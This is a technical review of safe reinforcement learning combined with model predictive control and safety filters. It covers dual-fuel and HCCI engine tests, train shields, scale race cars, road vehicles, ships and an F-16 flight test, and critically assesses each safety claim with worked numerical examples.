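Bedei, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Control*, tested a hybrid controller on a real engine. They used one cylinder of a four-cylinder, 4.5-litre Cummins diesel engine that burns hydrogen and diesel together. For each cycle, the MPC sets when the diesel injection starts and how long the diesel and hydrogen injections last. It predicts the load, the nitrogen oxides and the pressure rise rate with a neural network trained on engine measurements.

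The RL agent changes only the load that the MPC tries to reach. If the driver or test program requests a load $r$, the agent adds an offset $a$, and the MPC minimises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q\,(r_i + a_i - y_i)^2 + \text{other penalties},$$

where $y_i$ is the predicted load and $q$ a weight. The other penalties cover pressure rise rate, nitrogen oxides, fuel use and abrupt changes of input. The agent uses TD3 and sees five numbers: the last cycle's load, nitrogen oxides and pressure rise rate, and the current and previous requested loads. Its reward depends only on the load error, so safety is entirely the MPC's job.

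Bedei and colleagues imitated worn injectors by lowering the diesel pressure from 1,000 bar, the pressure in the network's training data, to 800 bar. Flow through a nozzle grows roughly with the square root of the pressure, so an injection of the same duration delivers about 11% less diesel. The network has no input for fuel pressure, and the MPC consistently injected too little. Its root-mean-square load error was 0.57 bar on a test profile with loads between 4.5 and 9 bar.

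The agent started from random weights and trained on the engine for 56 episodes of 2,000 cycles each. Every four episodes with exploration noise were followed by one without it. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, the 112,000 cycles would take about two and a half hours. After training, the load error on the test profile fell to 0.44 bar, an improvement of 23%.

Most of this came from a steady upward offset that compensated for the missing fuel. The agent also learned to set the requested load briefly too high at each upward step so the engine would reach the new load sooner, but the MPC's limits on how fast the injections could change reduced the benefit. In two stretches of about 150 cycles each, the agent kept raising its offset without effect because both injection durations were already at the MPC's limits.

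Bedei and colleagues name three limitations:

- The hybrid may fail if the model and the engine differ substantially.
- The MPC's constraints can rule out better solutions, and they may themselves no longer be accurate.
- The agent can do little to change the controller's behaviour, because it adjusts only the load reference.

They plan to let the agent adjust the MPC's weights as well. This would address the third limitation but not the other two.

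### How safe the MPC made the engine

Bedei and colleagues conclude that the MPC ensured safe inputs while the agent explored. The controller's design supports part of this claim. The agent's offset appears only in the cost function, so the network's output cannot loosen the MPC's limits or leave the solver without a solution in that cycle. The limits on injection duration also hold regardless of how the engine responds, because the MPC sets those durations.

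The limit on pressure rise rate is different because it applies to a prediction. The network learned to predict this rate at 1,000 bar, and the experiment deliberately made its predictions wrong. The only measurement the published model uses from the last cycle is the load. Suppose the limit were 9 bar per degree, the model predicted 8 and the engine produced 10. The sensor would measure the excess, but nothing in the published optimization problem would correct the next prediction, so the MPC could choose the same injection again.

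The chosen mismatch was probably a mild test of safety. Lower fuel pressure delivers less diesel than modeled, which should usually make combustion gentler. Raising the pressure to 1,200 bar would have delivered about 10% more diesel than modeled, and the MPC would have been more likely to underestimate the pressure rise during combustion. A fuel that ignites more easily could have the same effect.

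The published problem has no constraint tightening to absorb such errors. Sharma, Winkler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines*, trained a similar network for the same type of engine, with a root-mean-square error below 4.6% for every output. To estimate the margin needed, suppose the errors in pressure rise rate follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4.6%, and the MPC plans every cycle right up to its tightened limit. At 45,000 cycles an hour, a margin of 14% would still let about 60 cycles an hour exceed the real limit. Reducing this to the generator engine's $1.25\times10^{-7}$ an hour would require a margin of about 32%, and the errors would have to stay normally distributed even at sizes too rare for any practical test to observe.

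The MPC also has no terminal set, but this probably matters less. Sarkar and colleagues treat combustion at fixed speed and load as almost static, with each cycle starting afresh, so a controller can usually recover from a bad cycle by injecting less fuel in the next. However, there is a limit on how fast the injections may change. If it also applies to reductions, the MPC may need several cycles to cut the fuel and should plan for them.

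Bedei and colleagues report neither a numerical limit on pressure rise rate nor how many cycles exceeded it. Their final comparison lasted fewer than 2,000 cycles, or less than three minutes at 1,500 revolutions a minute. Even if no cycle exceeded the limit in three minutes, the zero-failure bound would support only a claim of fewer than 60 exceedances an hour.

The improvement in load tracking also lacks an important comparison. Control engineers have a standard remedy for a steady error of this kind, called offset-free MPC. After each cycle, the controller subtracts the predicted load from the measured one and adds the difference to its next predictions. Suppose the engine delivers 8% less load than the model predicts:

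| Cycle | Load the MPC asks of the model (bar) | Load the engine delivers (bar) | Correction for the next cycle (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 7.36 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 8.64 | 7.95 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 8.69 | 8.00 | −0.70 |

Real combustion varies from cycle to cycle, so the controller would have to average the correction and might need dozens of cycles, still far fewer than 112,000. The same method can also correct the predicted pressure rise rate, which makes the safety limit more accurate. An RL agent that shifts the load reference does not correct that prediction. RL may still add something, such as the learned overshoot at load steps, but measuring how much would require a comparison with offset-free MPC.

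Other researchers have improved MPC without RL. Gordon, in a thesis based on engine tests in Alberta and Aachen, reports that a nonlinear MPC stayed within its constraints and kept combustion timing close to its target. Chen, Kluge and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Generative Uncertainty*, train a second model on the measured errors of the MPC's prediction model. Their MPC can then predict a range of outcomes for each injection and keep the probability of breaking a limit below a chosen value. In simulation, it reduced the variation in combustion timing by over 28% and improved load tracking by over 26% compared with conventional MPC and a version that assumed normally distributed errors.

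*Safe Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Vahidi-Moghaddam, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to providing the missing margin. It tightens a barrier condition to cover the model's error, outside disturbances and the error of a fast approximation that replaces the MPC solver. The proof requires known bounds on the disturbances, and the powertrain example was a simulation.

### Reinforcement learning behind a nearest-neighbour monitor

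Bedei, Koch and colleagues trained an RL agent on their own engine hardware without MPC, checking each action against limits measured beforehand. The figures here are from the February 2026 revision of their paper.

The engine was a half-litre, single-cylinder research engine running in homogeneous charge compression ignition (HCCI) mode, in which compression ignites a well-mixed charge of fuel and air without a spark. HCCI is efficient and produces little nitrogen oxide or soot. But it relies on hot gas left over from the previous cycle, so one poor cycle can spoil the next. The agent, trained with DDPG, chose the lengths of the gasoline and ethanol injections and the valve timing that traps the hot gas.

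Before training began, a measuring program searched for the limits:

1. It sorts cycles into classes by how the previous cycle burned, mainly by the crank angle at which half the fuel had burned.
2. For each class, it starts from settings known to be safe at the requested load and moves outwards in small steps along fixed directions.
3. If the pressure rises by more than 5 bar per degree, or the load falls more than 0.3 bar below the target (a sign of misfiring), it records the distance from the starting point and turns back.
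4. It averages the distances recorded for the same class and direction, because combustion varies randomly.

This took 68,000 cycles, or about an hour and a half of running. During training, the monitor compares each proposed action with the nearest measured directions. The permitted distance from the starting point is

$$R_{\text{safe}} = 0.15 + \sum_l w_l R_l ,$$

where $R_l$ is the recorded limit in direction $l$. The weight $w_l$ is larger for closer directions and for limits based on more recordings. Suppose two neighbouring directions have limits of 0.6 and 0.8, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The permitted distance is then 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.80. If the agent proposes an action at a distance of 1.0, the monitor moves it back to 0.80 in the same direction.

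Bedei and colleagues added the 0.15 to allow actions slightly beyond the measured limits, which is the opposite of constraint tightening. They considered the limits conservative and wanted the agent to learn from small violations. That may be reasonable for a research engine with a cautious limit on pressure rise rate, but it would not be acceptable for a limit at which the cylinder head may crack.

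The monitor intervened often at first. In one class of cycles at a load of 3 bar, it replaced 88.5% of the agent's actions early in training, 53.2% after 12,500 cycles and 12.9% after 27,000. The reward included a penalty for each replacement, which taught the agent to stay within the limits. Training converged after about 50,000 cycles, which took 1.1 hours of running, or about two hours including pauses and occasional faults.

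The trained policy's load error was 0.1374 bar, compared with 0.107 bar for an earlier neural network controller. The policy exceeded the pressure rise limit in 19 cycles of the comparison run, and the earlier controller exceeded it in 330. However, the earlier controller could not take the limit into account, so the comparison is little evidence of how RL would perform against MPC. The policy's load error was lower than the hydrogen-diesel hybrid's, but this doesn't show that it is the better controller, because the engines differ and the HCCI engine ran at much lower loads.

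Bedei and colleagues then had the agent raise ethanol's share of the fuel energy to 50%. This took the engine outside the region covered by the measuring program, so they switched the monitor off. They reduced the exploration noise and let the policy change slowly:

| | At the start | After 60,000 cycles | After 120,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in ethanol share (percentage points) | 35.0 | 21.2 | 4.2 |
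| Load error (bar) | 0.139 | 0.224 | 0.237 |
| Cycles over the pressure rise limit in a test run | 159 | 64 | 4 |

The engine survived, and violations became rarer as training went on. But nobody knows the limits for a new fuel, and slow exploration makes a damaging step less likely but does not rule it out. The same starting policy had exceeded the limit only 19 times in the first experiment, and Bedei and colleagues do not explain why it did so 159 times in this one. Such a large difference is a good reason to repeat a test before relying on its result.

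The monitor has a practical advantage over a nonlinear MPC because it needs very little computation. The policy ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer without guaranteed calculation times, and met its nine-millisecond deadline in over 99.9% of cycles. Even one missed deadline per 1,000 cycles would mean 45 an hour, so the monitor runs on a separate real-time controller and serves as the fallback.

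The short deadline also affects the measurements. The software can't calculate the IMEP, which measures the load, from the full pressure curve until the end of the expansion stroke, and that is too late for the next decision. It therefore predicts the rest of the curve from the pressure 50 degrees after the piston's highest point, assuming that no fuel burns after that. If fuel burns unusually late in a cycle, the agent receives a wrong value for the load.

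### Training on a model of the engine

Sharma and colleagues trained their RL agents on a neural network model of a hydrogen-diesel engine so that no untrained agent would explore on the engine itself. They fitted the model to measurements from 85,000 engine cycles with random inputs, then ran the finished policies on the real engine. Each decision took one millisecond, a sixth of the time a comparable MPC needed.

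Nothing checks the policy's actions on the engine, although the paper's title includes the word "safe". The agents learned to respect limits only through penalties in the reward, which Sharma and colleagues call "soft-safety". They plot the engine results but report no load error or number of violations. The random inputs also had to be safe, so the engineers needed at least a rough idea of the limits before collecting the data.

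Norouzi Yengeje (2022), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Modeling and Control*, added a filter to a DDPG agent for diesel emissions. The filter changes the agent's proposed inputs as little as needed to keep predicted nitrogen oxides at or below 500 parts per million (ppm) and predicted torque at or below 500 N m. It predicts only one step ahead, using a linear model of a nonlinear engine, and has no margin for the resulting model error. Norouzi Yengeje trained and tested the controller entirely in a detailed engine simulation.

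The filtered agent took 3,189 episodes to reach its highest reward, and an unfiltered one took 1,572. Each episode covered 40 seconds of engine time but took almost six minutes to compute, so the filtered agent needed about 13 days and the unfiltered one about six. Once trained, both stayed within the limits. Norouzi Yengeje concludes that the filter is crucial for learning on a real engine but unnecessary for training in simulation.

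The second half of that conclusion holds only for training. The finished policy may still need a filter in service, because the unfiltered agent passed its final test in the same simulator where it had learned to avoid the limits.

The thesis also compares the filtered agent with an MPC that uses a neural network model, and with a simulated version of Cummins's production controller:

| Controller | Average nitrogen oxides (ppm) | Load error | Fuel per cycle (mg) | Computing time per cycle (ms) |
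|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 377 | 3.95% | 46.0 | Not reported |
| Filtered RL | 260 | 3.85% | 46.8 | 4.5 |
| MPC | 290 | 1.90% | 44.4 | 12.2 |

RL produced the least nitrogen oxide, but MPC followed the load more closely and used 5% less fuel. These results depend partly on how the reward and cost functions weight emissions, load following and fuel use, so different functions could change the order. Both controllers are fast enough for the 80-millisecond cycle.

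Iterative learning control, a much simpler method, did better than RL on a repeating load pattern. It corrects each repetition using the errors from the last. With the same filter, it learned the pattern in 33 repetitions and had a load error of 0.51%, compared with 5.23% for RL. Without the filter, it kept breaking the limits even after it had learned the pattern. The method suits a stationary engine with a repeating duty better than a vehicle, whose load rarely follows the same pattern twice.

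### Replacing the network with a table

Developers can also train a network with RL but leave it out of the finished engine. Kampmeier and colleagues do this with the residual method described earlier, in which the agent adds small corrections to an existing map. The map is a table that gives the desired air mass for each combination of engine speed and injected fuel. After training, they evaluate the policy at each point of the table, add the corrections to the old values and discard the network. They can then train again, starting from the improved table.

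This largely removes the traceability problem. A table with 16 speeds and 16 fuel quantities, for example, has 256 numbers. Engineers can plot them, look for sudden jumps and compare each one with the previous calibration. The software that reads the table does not change, and no learning takes place in service.

Kampmeier and colleagues tested the method on a production control unit connected to a simulated two-litre diesel engine. They started from a deliberately poor map and ran five rounds on a seven-minute section of a standard driving cycle. The agent gathered 295 hours of engine time, and the training calculations took another 116. Over that section, nitrogen oxides fell from between 3.5 and 4 grams to 1.05 grams. The manufacturer's map produced more nitrogen oxides but slightly less soot.

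The best agent's total reward was −570.6, less than 1% better than the −574.9 for the manufacturer's map. Matching an expert calibration from a poor start with almost no manual work is still useful. However, the score is for the agent, not the table made from its policy, and the conversion loses some precision. Kampmeier and colleagues say the table can compete with the manufacturer's but is not necessarily superior.

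The agent changed the table most where the engine ran often and left rarely visited areas almost unchanged. This is helpful because the agent had little data in those areas, and the old values had already been tested. Engineers still need to check the transition between changed and unchanged areas, where neighbouring values may differ too much. In this case, the table largely kept its original structure and gradients.

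The method works best for functions with few inputs. A table with ten values for each of the HCCI agent's eight measurements would have 100 million entries. A table also has no lookahead or memory of earlier cycles, so the engine still needs a separate way to enforce a pressure limit. For a company that wants better fuel economy or emissions under existing rules, a learned table seems the easiest of these options to justify to an assessor.

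### Other powertrains and aircraft engines

Some related powertrain studies have tested controllers on hardware where mistakes are less dangerous. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines RL with a model-based controller to damp vibrations in a drivetrain with some play. The test bench uses a linear motor in place of an engine. The researchers trained five policies from different random starting points, tested all five on the bench, and reported the average error and its spread. Few engine studies do this, although a single training run can do well by chance.

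Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, combine a barrier function with Gaussian processes so that an agent can explore a vehicle's thermal system safely. They followed this with a hardware test, reported in *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system* (2026). Temperatures change more slowly than cylinder pressure, so a safety layer has much more time to detect and correct a mistake.

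Most work on aircraft engines is still done in simulation. *Safety-constrained transient control for aero-engines* uses adaptive dynamic programming, a close relative of RL, with limits on both the engine's state and its inputs. In simulations of a JT9D, which powered early Boeing 747s, its controller cut acceleration time by 24.6% compared with a conventional controller and an MPC. Published hardware tests of hybrid controllers seem to be even rarer for marine engines and industrial gas turbines.

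Dong, Zhu and colleagues use real measurements only to build the simulator. They train a neural network on test data from an aircraft engine, and an RL agent then learns in this simulated engine. This avoids the errors of a theoretical model, but engineers normally run such tests well away from surge, a violent breakdown of the airflow through the compressor. The simulator is therefore least reliable near the surge limit, which the agent most needs to learn about to control the engine safely.

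## Testing on road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft

An engine can usually recover from a bad combustion cycle if the controller injects less fuel in the next one. The nearest equivalent for a vehicle is to stop, but stopping is not always safe. A train can wait on its track, but other cars may hit a car that stops on a motorway, and an aircraft has to keep flying. Safety is also harder to assure when engineers cannot predict the vehicle's own motion well, and harder still when they have to predict what other people will do.

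### Trains on protected track

The signalling system reserves the track ahead of a train up to a point called the end of its movement authority. The train must stop before that point. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, start from a train controller that engineers can prove safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that mix software with continuous motion. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$, and its authority ends at $e$. It can brake at $B$, accelerate at $A$, and goes at most $T$ seconds between decisions. The controller may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

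$$x + vT + \tfrac12 AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e .$$

The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating for $T$ seconds, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. For example, a train moving at 40 m/s that accelerates at 0.5 m/s², brakes at 0.7 m/s² and has a controller that updates its command once a second may accelerate only if at least 1,212 m of reserved track remain.

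The proof uses the invariant $x + v^2/2B \le e$, which means the train could still stop in time if it braked now. During braking, the stopping distance shrinks by the distance travelled, so the left side stays constant. The condition on acceleration ensures that the invariant still holds at the next decision, and therefore at every later one, whatever a learned policy outputs. An RL agent can search for the fastest or most economical way to drive, and a shield makes the train brake whenever the agent selects acceleration and the condition fails. The shield only evaluates a formula, so it needs no solver and its running time is easy to bound.

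Real brakes don't deliver exactly what the controller commands. Feng and colleagues allow for this with $a = cu + s$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration, $a$ the actual one, and $c$ and $s$ are unknown constants. The shield can rely only on a braking rate of $\underline{c}B - \bar s$, where $\underline c$ is the lowest possible value of $c$ and $\bar s$ the highest possible value of $s$. It tightens these bounds as it measures the train's response:

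| | Lowest $c$ | Highest $s$ (m/s²) | Braking the shield relies on (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1,739 m |
| After some measurements | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.645 | 1,240 m |

In this invented example, measurement recovers about 500 m of usable track. The rules for updating the bounds have their own proofs, and tighter bounds may only enlarge the set of permitted states. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. A second version handles an unknown slope by assuming a limit on how quickly it changes along the track. If the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most 0.0002 m/s² per metre, measuring it at one point bounds the effect 100 m ahead to within 0.02 m/s².

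Wet leaves on the rails would be a problem for the first version, which treats $c$ as constant. Measurements on dry rails could support a lower bound of 0.95 just before the train reaches a stretch where $c$ is 0.5. The shield would then permit a speed from which the train cannot stop in time, even though the proof is correct. A developer could set the lower bound at 0.5 from the start, but the shield would then have to allow about 2,400 m to stop from 40 m/s, on dry rails too. The alternative is to find a reliable way to detect poor grip ahead.

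### Miniature race cars

A car alone on a closed track has no traffic to avoid, but it can lose grip in two directions. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested a filter on a 1:28 scale car. They believed it was the first experiment with a predictive safety filter on such a fast and strongly nonlinear system. The track was 0.8 m wide, a generous 22 m at full size, and an external motion-capture system measured the car's position.

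The filter planned 60 steps ahead, 80 times a second, so each plan covered 0.75 seconds. Each plan ended in a terminal set of states near the centre line, from which a simple controller can follow the track at constant speed, so the car did not have to be stationary at the end. Tearle and colleagues designed this set using 21 values of track curvature. They then searched 1,000 times, from random starting points, for a state in the set from which the car would leave it, and found none. This is good evidence that the car would stay in the set, though such a search can miss a counterexample that an exhaustive verifier would find.

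The proof does not strictly cover the experiment, for two reasons. First, the terminal set is invariant only while the track's curvature stays constant, and the curvature changes abruptly where a straight meets a bend. The controller coped with these changes in practice. Second, Tearle and colleagues replaced the track limits and the terminal condition with penalties so that the solver would always find a plan.

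In one test, a person driving with a joystick deliberately failed to steer into corners or swerved towards the wall, and the filter kept the car on the track throughout the lap. In another, a neural network was trained to copy a racing MPC by imitation learning rather than RL, but the filter does not depend on how the policy was trained. At first the network steered to cut corners and the filter corrected it repeatedly. By the fifth round of training, the network needed almost no major corrections. The results are plots of individual laps, so they show that the filter can work but not how often it fails or how much it increases lap time.

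### Varying the MPC's weights on a full-size car

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024) use an RL agent to tune an MPC as the MPC drives a simulated Volkswagen T7 around racetracks at up to 37.5 m/s. Every 1.6 seconds, the agent chooses one of 26 sets of cost weights, of which some suit straights, some suit bends, and a few are compromises. An automatic search selected these sets beforehand by simulating 450 candidates and rejecting any that broke the MPC's limits or let the car stray too far from its path.

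Even before training, when its choices were arbitrary, the agent followed the path about as well as an expert-tuned MPC. After three hours of training (1.5 million steps), it balanced path and speed errors better than any single set of weights, and it also did so on a track that neither the search nor the training had used.

Zarrouki and colleagues conclude that restricting the agent to this catalogue makes the learning safe. The restriction removes the worst choices, but each set of weights passed its test while held constant, and switching between good sets can still destabilise a vehicle. With 26 sets there are 650 possible switches, few enough to test each one from many speeds and positions. The sets also contain the penalties for breaking the MPC's softened limits, so when the agent changes the weights, it also changes how strictly the MPC enforces those limits. Keeping these penalties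 constant would make the safety argument much simpler.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that their method of switching between controllers is safe. They compute an invariant set for each controller, and the agent may choose only a controller whose set contains the current state. The chosen controller keeps the plant inside its set, so the agent has at least one safe choice at every step, however often it switches. They applied the method to adaptive cruise control, which has simple dynamics. Computing such sets for a van near the limit of its tyres' grip would be far harder.

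### Learning and filtering on real vehicles

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, began with 24 demonstrations by a human driver and continued to train a policy on a real uncrewed ground vehicle. The policy proposed where the vehicle should go next, and an MPC-based filter changed the proposal if the predicted path came too close to an obstacle. A second network learned to predict future corrections, which taught the policy to avoid situations that would require them.

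Each entry in the table shows how often the vehicle completed a course safely in 20 trials. For these tests, Li and colleagues switched off the filter's corrections to the learned policies, but an MPC still steered the vehicle along the chosen path.

| Controller | One side of an obstacle blocked | Figure of eight | Corner not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed MPC with safety constraints | 100% | 95% | 85% |
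| Policy trained only on demonstrations | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Policy after further training on the vehicle | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Further training clearly helped. The filter corrected 0.68% of the policy's proposals on the first course, down from 4.31%. The trained policy was also 8% faster than the fixed MPC on the figure of eight and kept slightly more clearance. On the new corner, it succeeded 19 times and the MPC 17 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

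The fixed MPC hit an obstacle on the new corner despite its safety constraints. The theorem in *Beyond Safe Execution* assumes that the MPC problem stays solvable and that model error is limited. Let $h$ be the clearance beyond the required minimum. If each step leaves at least $\rho h - \epsilon$, then a vehicle that starts with $h \ge 0$ always satisfies

$$h \ge -\frac{\epsilon}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and an error of 5 cm per step, the vehicle could come 50 cm closer than the required clearance allows. The designer would have to add 50 cm to that clearance, and would first need evidence that the error never exceeds 5 cm per step.

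A human can also act as the filter. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a person took over whenever a learning vehicle drove badly. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps, and after 80,000 the vehicle could complete its route without help. This method needs no model of the vehicle, but the person has to notice danger and react in time, so it suits slow test vehicles better than fast ones.

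Two studies used cars near the limit of their grip. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, built a filter that keeps a human racing driver within the road edges. The vehicle model has eight state variables, too many for an exact Hamilton-Jacobi calculation, so they trained a neural network to approximate the set of safe states. They concentrated the training on trajectories that only just stay on the road, which reduced the number of failures. The filter takes about 3 milliseconds per decision, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the network's approximation is.

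*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested a learned policy for emergency swerves on a production car. The car travelled at about 15 m/s on a surface with a friction coefficient of roughly 0.3, with electronic stability control switched off. At that speed, a car needs about 38 m to stop on such a surface, compared with 13 m at a coefficient of 0.9, so steering around an obstacle may be the only way to miss it. The policy avoided the obstacle with a larger margin than the baseline. The test was demanding, but it used only one prepared surface, so it does not show how the policy would respond to a patch of dry road halfway through the swerve.

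### How much a filter costs when the policy has several options

A policy may consider passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A filter that tracks only the preferred option can get stuck if that route is blocked, even when the other is free. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all the options at once. The policy describes each manoeuvre $m$ by an average trajectory $\mu_m$, a spread $\Sigma_m$ and a weight $\alpha_m$. Among trajectories $x_{0:N}$ that satisfy the constraints, the filter looks for the one that minimises

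$$-\log \sum_m \alpha_m\, \mathcal N(x_{0:N};\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the normal density. It therefore prefers a trajectory close to at least one of the policy's manoeuvres. An average of left and right scores badly if it is far from both.

They tested it in 100 simulated parking scenarios. In half of them, a wall blocked the options that the policy initially preferred. With plans covering two seconds, the results were:

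| Filter | Parked, preferred side blocked | Parked, open layout | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the preferred manoeuvre | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Not reported for this comparison |
| Filters four manoeuvres separately, then picks one | 0 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 237 to 351 ms |
| Considers all four together | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 80 to 81 ms |

No filtered run ended in a collision. With one-second plans, the vehicle never reached a parking space in either layout under the two older filters, while the new filter succeeded in 98 of 100 scenarios. The older filters failed by stopping the vehicle, so collision counts alone would not show any difference between the three filters.

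The new filter's average return was 31% to 38% below that of the unfiltered policy. This overstates the loss caused by the filter, because Jun and Joa measured the unfiltered return in a car park without obstacles. They also prove an upper limit on the loss, but it is too loose to help a designer. With a discount factor of 0.99, a divergence of only 0.01 between the filtered and unfiltered policies, and no action more than 1 point better or worse than the policy's average, the limit is 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100.

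The filter has no terminal set, and Jun and Joa state that it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. That probably mattered little in this simulation, because the car model reaches any commanded speed within one step of 0.1 s. A simulated car moving at 3 m/s can stop within that step, a deceleration of 30 m/s². The missing terminal set would matter much more on a car with real brakes. Computing time is also tight, because each step's computation takes 80 milliseconds on a fast desktop computer, leaving only 20 milliseconds before the next step.

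### When other road users are part of the model

Suppose a car follows another at 28 m/s. It reacts after 0.1 s and can brake at 6 m/s². If both cars brake as hard as they can, the following car needs a gap of

$$0.1\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{v^2}{2\,b},$$

where $b$ is the braking of the car ahead.

| Assumption about the car ahead | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| It brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 2.8 m |
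| It brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| It can stop instantly, for example by hitting a stationary lorry | 68 m |

The following car's model and brakes are the same in every row. A one-second gap (28 m at this speed) is safe under the second assumption and unsafe under the third. No gap is safe in every case, because a third car can pull in 10 m ahead and brake. The controller can therefore guarantee only that it did not create the danger. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for self-driving cars, takes this approach by defining safe distances under stated assumptions about reasonable behaviour.

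Uncertainty about other drivers also grows quickly as the controller plans further ahead. If a nearby car may brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², its possible positions spread over 5.5 m after one second and 50 m after three, even without lane changes. An MPC that avoided every possible position would rarely find a way through dense traffic. Designers therefore leave out unlikely behaviour, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. If the predictions cover 99.9% of encounters and the car has 100 encounters an hour, another driver will do something outside the predictions every ten hours on average. Most of these surprises will be harmless, but to keep crashes below $10^{-8}$ an hour, fewer than one in ten million can end in a crash. The MPC's proof cannot show that this limit is met, because its assumptions do not hold in these encounters.

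Simulated traffic gives a sense of how difficult this is. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, combined RL and MPC on a three-lane motorway. Their MPC simplifies the problem around its previous plan to save computing time, so a car that plans to stay behind a lorry tends to keep that plan even when overtaking would be better. The RL policy proposes a different trajectory, and the MPC simplifies the problem around that one instead. The MPC does not have to follow the proposal, and it still computes the final command. They ran 1,000 episodes for each controller and traffic density:

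| Controller | Crashed or left the road, light traffic | Crashed or left the road, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| Constrained RL alone | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| RL trajectory, then MPC | 21.5% | 35.3% |

The hybrid was clearly better than reinforcement learning or MPC alone, and in light traffic it also drove closer to its target speed. But it still failed in more than a fifth of the easier episodes, and MPC alone was a weak baseline because it failed in most of them. Fischer and colleagues softened the MPC's collision constraints, so it could return a plan that ended in a collision.

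The test was also easier than real traffic. The other cars never changed lanes, and they followed a simple driver model that reacted to the controlled car only once it entered their lane. The method produced each proposed trajectory by running this simulation forward under the learned policy, so the proposal reflected how the simulated drivers would actually react. A car on a real road would need its own model of other drivers, and errors in that model would probably make the results worse. Fischer and colleagues describe the computing time added by the forward simulation as relatively high, but they did not measure it.

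### Ships

A ship has no brakes, so it slows down by reversing its propellers, and wind and current can keep moving it afterwards. Suppose a ferry approaches a quay at 2 m/s and its thrusters can slow it at 0.05 m/s². It needs 40 m to stop in calm conditions, but 67 m if a gust pushes it towards the quay with an acceleration of 0.02 m/s².

A ferry that has stopped still needs thrust to stay in place. The terminal set in a predictive safety filter for a learned docking policy therefore has to require both zero speed and enough spare thrust to withstand the strongest expected wind. If the force of the wind can exceed the available thrust, the filter must abort the approach while the ferry still has room to turn away. After a power failure, the ferry can neither hold its position nor turn away, so the safety argument has to cover the electrical system as well as the controller.

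A large ship in open water moves slowly, which leaves plenty of time for computation, but its controller must plan much further ahead. At 8 m/s, with a deceleration of 0.02 m/s², the ship takes 1,600 m and almost seven minutes to stop. Another ship at the same speed can travel 3.2 km in that time, so the plan relies on that ship obeying the collision regulations. The controlled ship's own response is also uncertain because it changes with cargo, water depth and distance to the bank. An error bound measured on an empty ship in deep water may not hold when the same ship enters harbour fully loaded.

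### Aircraft

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safety filter on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The filter repeatedly simulates a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as rolling level and pulling up, and calculates how close the aircraft would come to its limits. If $h$ is the margin to the limits, $h_b$ the margin inside a small set of states known to be safe, and $\varphi_b(t,x)$ the state after $t$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, the overall margin is

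$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{ h_b\big(\varphi_b(T,x)\big),\ \min_{0\le t\le T} h\big(\varphi_b(t,x)\big)\Big\}.$$

Suppose a jet is descending at 100 m/s towards an altitude floor of 1,000 m, and the backup manoeuvre accelerates it upward at 30 m/s². The jet would lose 167 m before levelling off, so at 1,200 m, which is 200 m above the floor, its margin is only 33 m.

The filter then blends the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share rises as the margin shrinks, and the backup takes over completely at the edge of the safe region. This share depends on a calculated margin, so training cannot change it, unlike the weight in the learned blend described earlier. The method needs no optimisation in flight, but it may intervene earlier than necessary because it is based on only one way of escaping.

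Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, with limits on g-forces, altitude and the permitted area. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the filter enforced them every time. The pilot was a reasonable substitute for a learned agent, which was not tested, because the guarantee does not depend on where the commands come from. However, a neural network may change its commands much faster than a person can, so a sensible next step would be to test a network's commands on the real actuators.

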